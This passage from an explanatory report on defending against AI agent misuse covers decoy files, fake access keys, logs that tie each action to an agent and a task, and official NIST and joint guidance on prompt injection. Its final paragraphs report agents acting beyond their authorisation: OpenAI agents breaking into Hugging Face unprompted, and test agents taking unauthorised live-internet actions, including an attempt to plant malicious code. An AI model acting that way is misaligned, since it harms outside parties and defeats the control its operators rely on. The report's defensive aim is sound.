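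Decoys work less well with an assistant such as Copilot, because it searches broadly and may retrieve a fake salary file in answer to an innocent question. That would set off a false alarm and give the employee a wrong answer. A capable model may also recognise a crude decoy, such as a customer with no orders, and leave it out.

A fake access key avoids some of these problems. The company leaves it in a settings file and sets an alarm for any attempt to log in with it. Reading the file doesn't set off the alarm, so a coding assistant can work normally. An attempt to use the key is strong evidence that somebody has taken it. The alarm comes only after the theft, but it could have helped victims of the Nx attack, because attackers didn't use some of the stolen credentials until several hours or days later.

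### Logs that name the agent and the task

If a finance manager's account opens 600 documents in one morning, the manager may be preparing an audit, an agent may be doing it for them, or a thief may have their password. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops standards for online login, warns that when an agent uses a person's credentials, its actions look the same as that person's in every audit log. Investigators then cannot determine whether the person or the agent was responsible. A baseline of normal activity built from such a log is also inaccurate for both, because it mixes their very different reading patterns.

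The remedy is to give each agent its own identity and record whom it was working for. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a concept paper for the American standards agency NIST, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) propose linking each action to the agent and the agent to a user, and tracking the sources of the agent's data. ASD's ACSC and its partners add that logs should record which tools the agent used and what information it retrieved.

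These records would be much more useful if each entry included a task number. A reviewer might then see that the manager's agent opened the payroll file while looking up the end date of a photocopier lease. The agent opened a normal number of files, but the payroll file was irrelevant to the task. The software that runs the agent should assign the task number and save the user's original request, because an agent that has read hostile text may describe its task wrongly.

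Such logs can also help detect an intruder's agent. If every approved agent signs its requests with its own key, hundreds of rapid, unsigned reads from an employee's account suggest an unapproved agent or a thief. The company would first have to give its unofficial agents keys, or they would cause most of the alarms.

Detailed logs can also create problems. Agents produce long, repetitive records, which the joint guidance warns can bury useful signals. A log that keeps everything an agent read is also another central copy of the company's sensitive data, which an intruder could steal without having to collect it first. Recording the identifiers of the records instead of their contents reduces both problems, though investigators then cannot see the injected text. The joint guidance also recommends denying agents write access to the logs, so that an attacker cannot have an agent erase the record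 of its actions.

Booth and colleagues leave open how to judge the sensitivity of data once an agent has combined it. FIDES limits the combined data to people who are allowed to read every part, but an employee may be allowed to read any of 3,000 customer records and still have no good reason to hold them all in one file.

### What official guidance recommends

Official advice mostly recommends intervening at the same points the cases suggest. David C compares prompt injection with SQL injection, in which an attacker's input runs as a database command. Developers can prevent SQL injection by sending commands and data to the database separately. A language model has no such separation, so David C calls it an "inherently confusable deputy" and argues that prompt injection may never be fully preventable. Recent models resist it far better than those of 2025, but an attack can still occasionally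 succeed.

David C therefore puts more weight on fixed limits outside the model, and cites a rule from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. Under this rule, an agent reading a customer's ticket could not have opened the token table, and Copilot could not have used company files after retrieving an outsider's email. The rule would also block reasonable requests, such as asking Copilot to compare a supplier's emailed quote with last year's prices. It offers no protection against the Nx malware, which already had the user's privileges.

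The joint guidance is stricter. It advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad access to sensitive data. Following this literally would rule out most of the business agents in the table, and many companies already use agents in ways it advises against. The advice is more realistic as a starting point for a new agent, whose access the company can widen as it learns how the agent behaves.

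The agencies also recommend human approval for actions where a mistake could do serious harm, such as sending data out of the network. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post, warns of the same approval fatigue that Supabase described. Requiring approval would cause less fatigue if a person approved each new destination once and software then enforced the list of approved destinations. An agent that writes to new customers every day would still produce a steady stream of requests.

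NIST's detailed controls for agents are unfinished. In October 2026, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* still listed the controls for single agents and groups of agents as proposals. (American agencies have had to call AI "super intelligence" since September.) On 9 November, NIST (2026) published a draft classification of attacks on agents and ways to mitigate them, with comments open until 18 December. By contrast, NIST (2026) released the final version of its guidelines on protecting access tokens, which Galluzzo and Regenscheid had drafted, on 15 September, so official advice is most complete for thefts like the Drift case, which did not need an agent.

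Most of the guidance on agents is written for organisations that run them, not for victims of attacks that use them. The joint guidance partly fills this gap by treating agent security as part of ordinary security, since narrow permissions, short-lived credentials and separated networks limit an intruder's agent as well as the company's own.

AI agents can also take unauthorised actions when there is no attacker. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without a person directing them to. *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue* (Bhushan, 2026) contrasts this with tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, in which agents did not need to escape their sandbox. In 10 of 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge, they took 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet, including an attempt to add malicious code to a public project.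 The sandbox worked as intended, but it allowed the agents to do more than the institute had authorised.

NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) covers this kind of incident. The guidance is voluntary and mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. It excludes actions that result from prompt injection, because an attacker has directed those. But its technical advice closely matches the controls that would have stopped the thefts: least privilege, a strict list of permitted network destinations and a monitored gateway for any remaining traffic. It also advises organisations to expect agents to find and exploit misconfigurations frequently. Removing an agent's permission to open the payroll folder is therefore much safer than instructing it not to.
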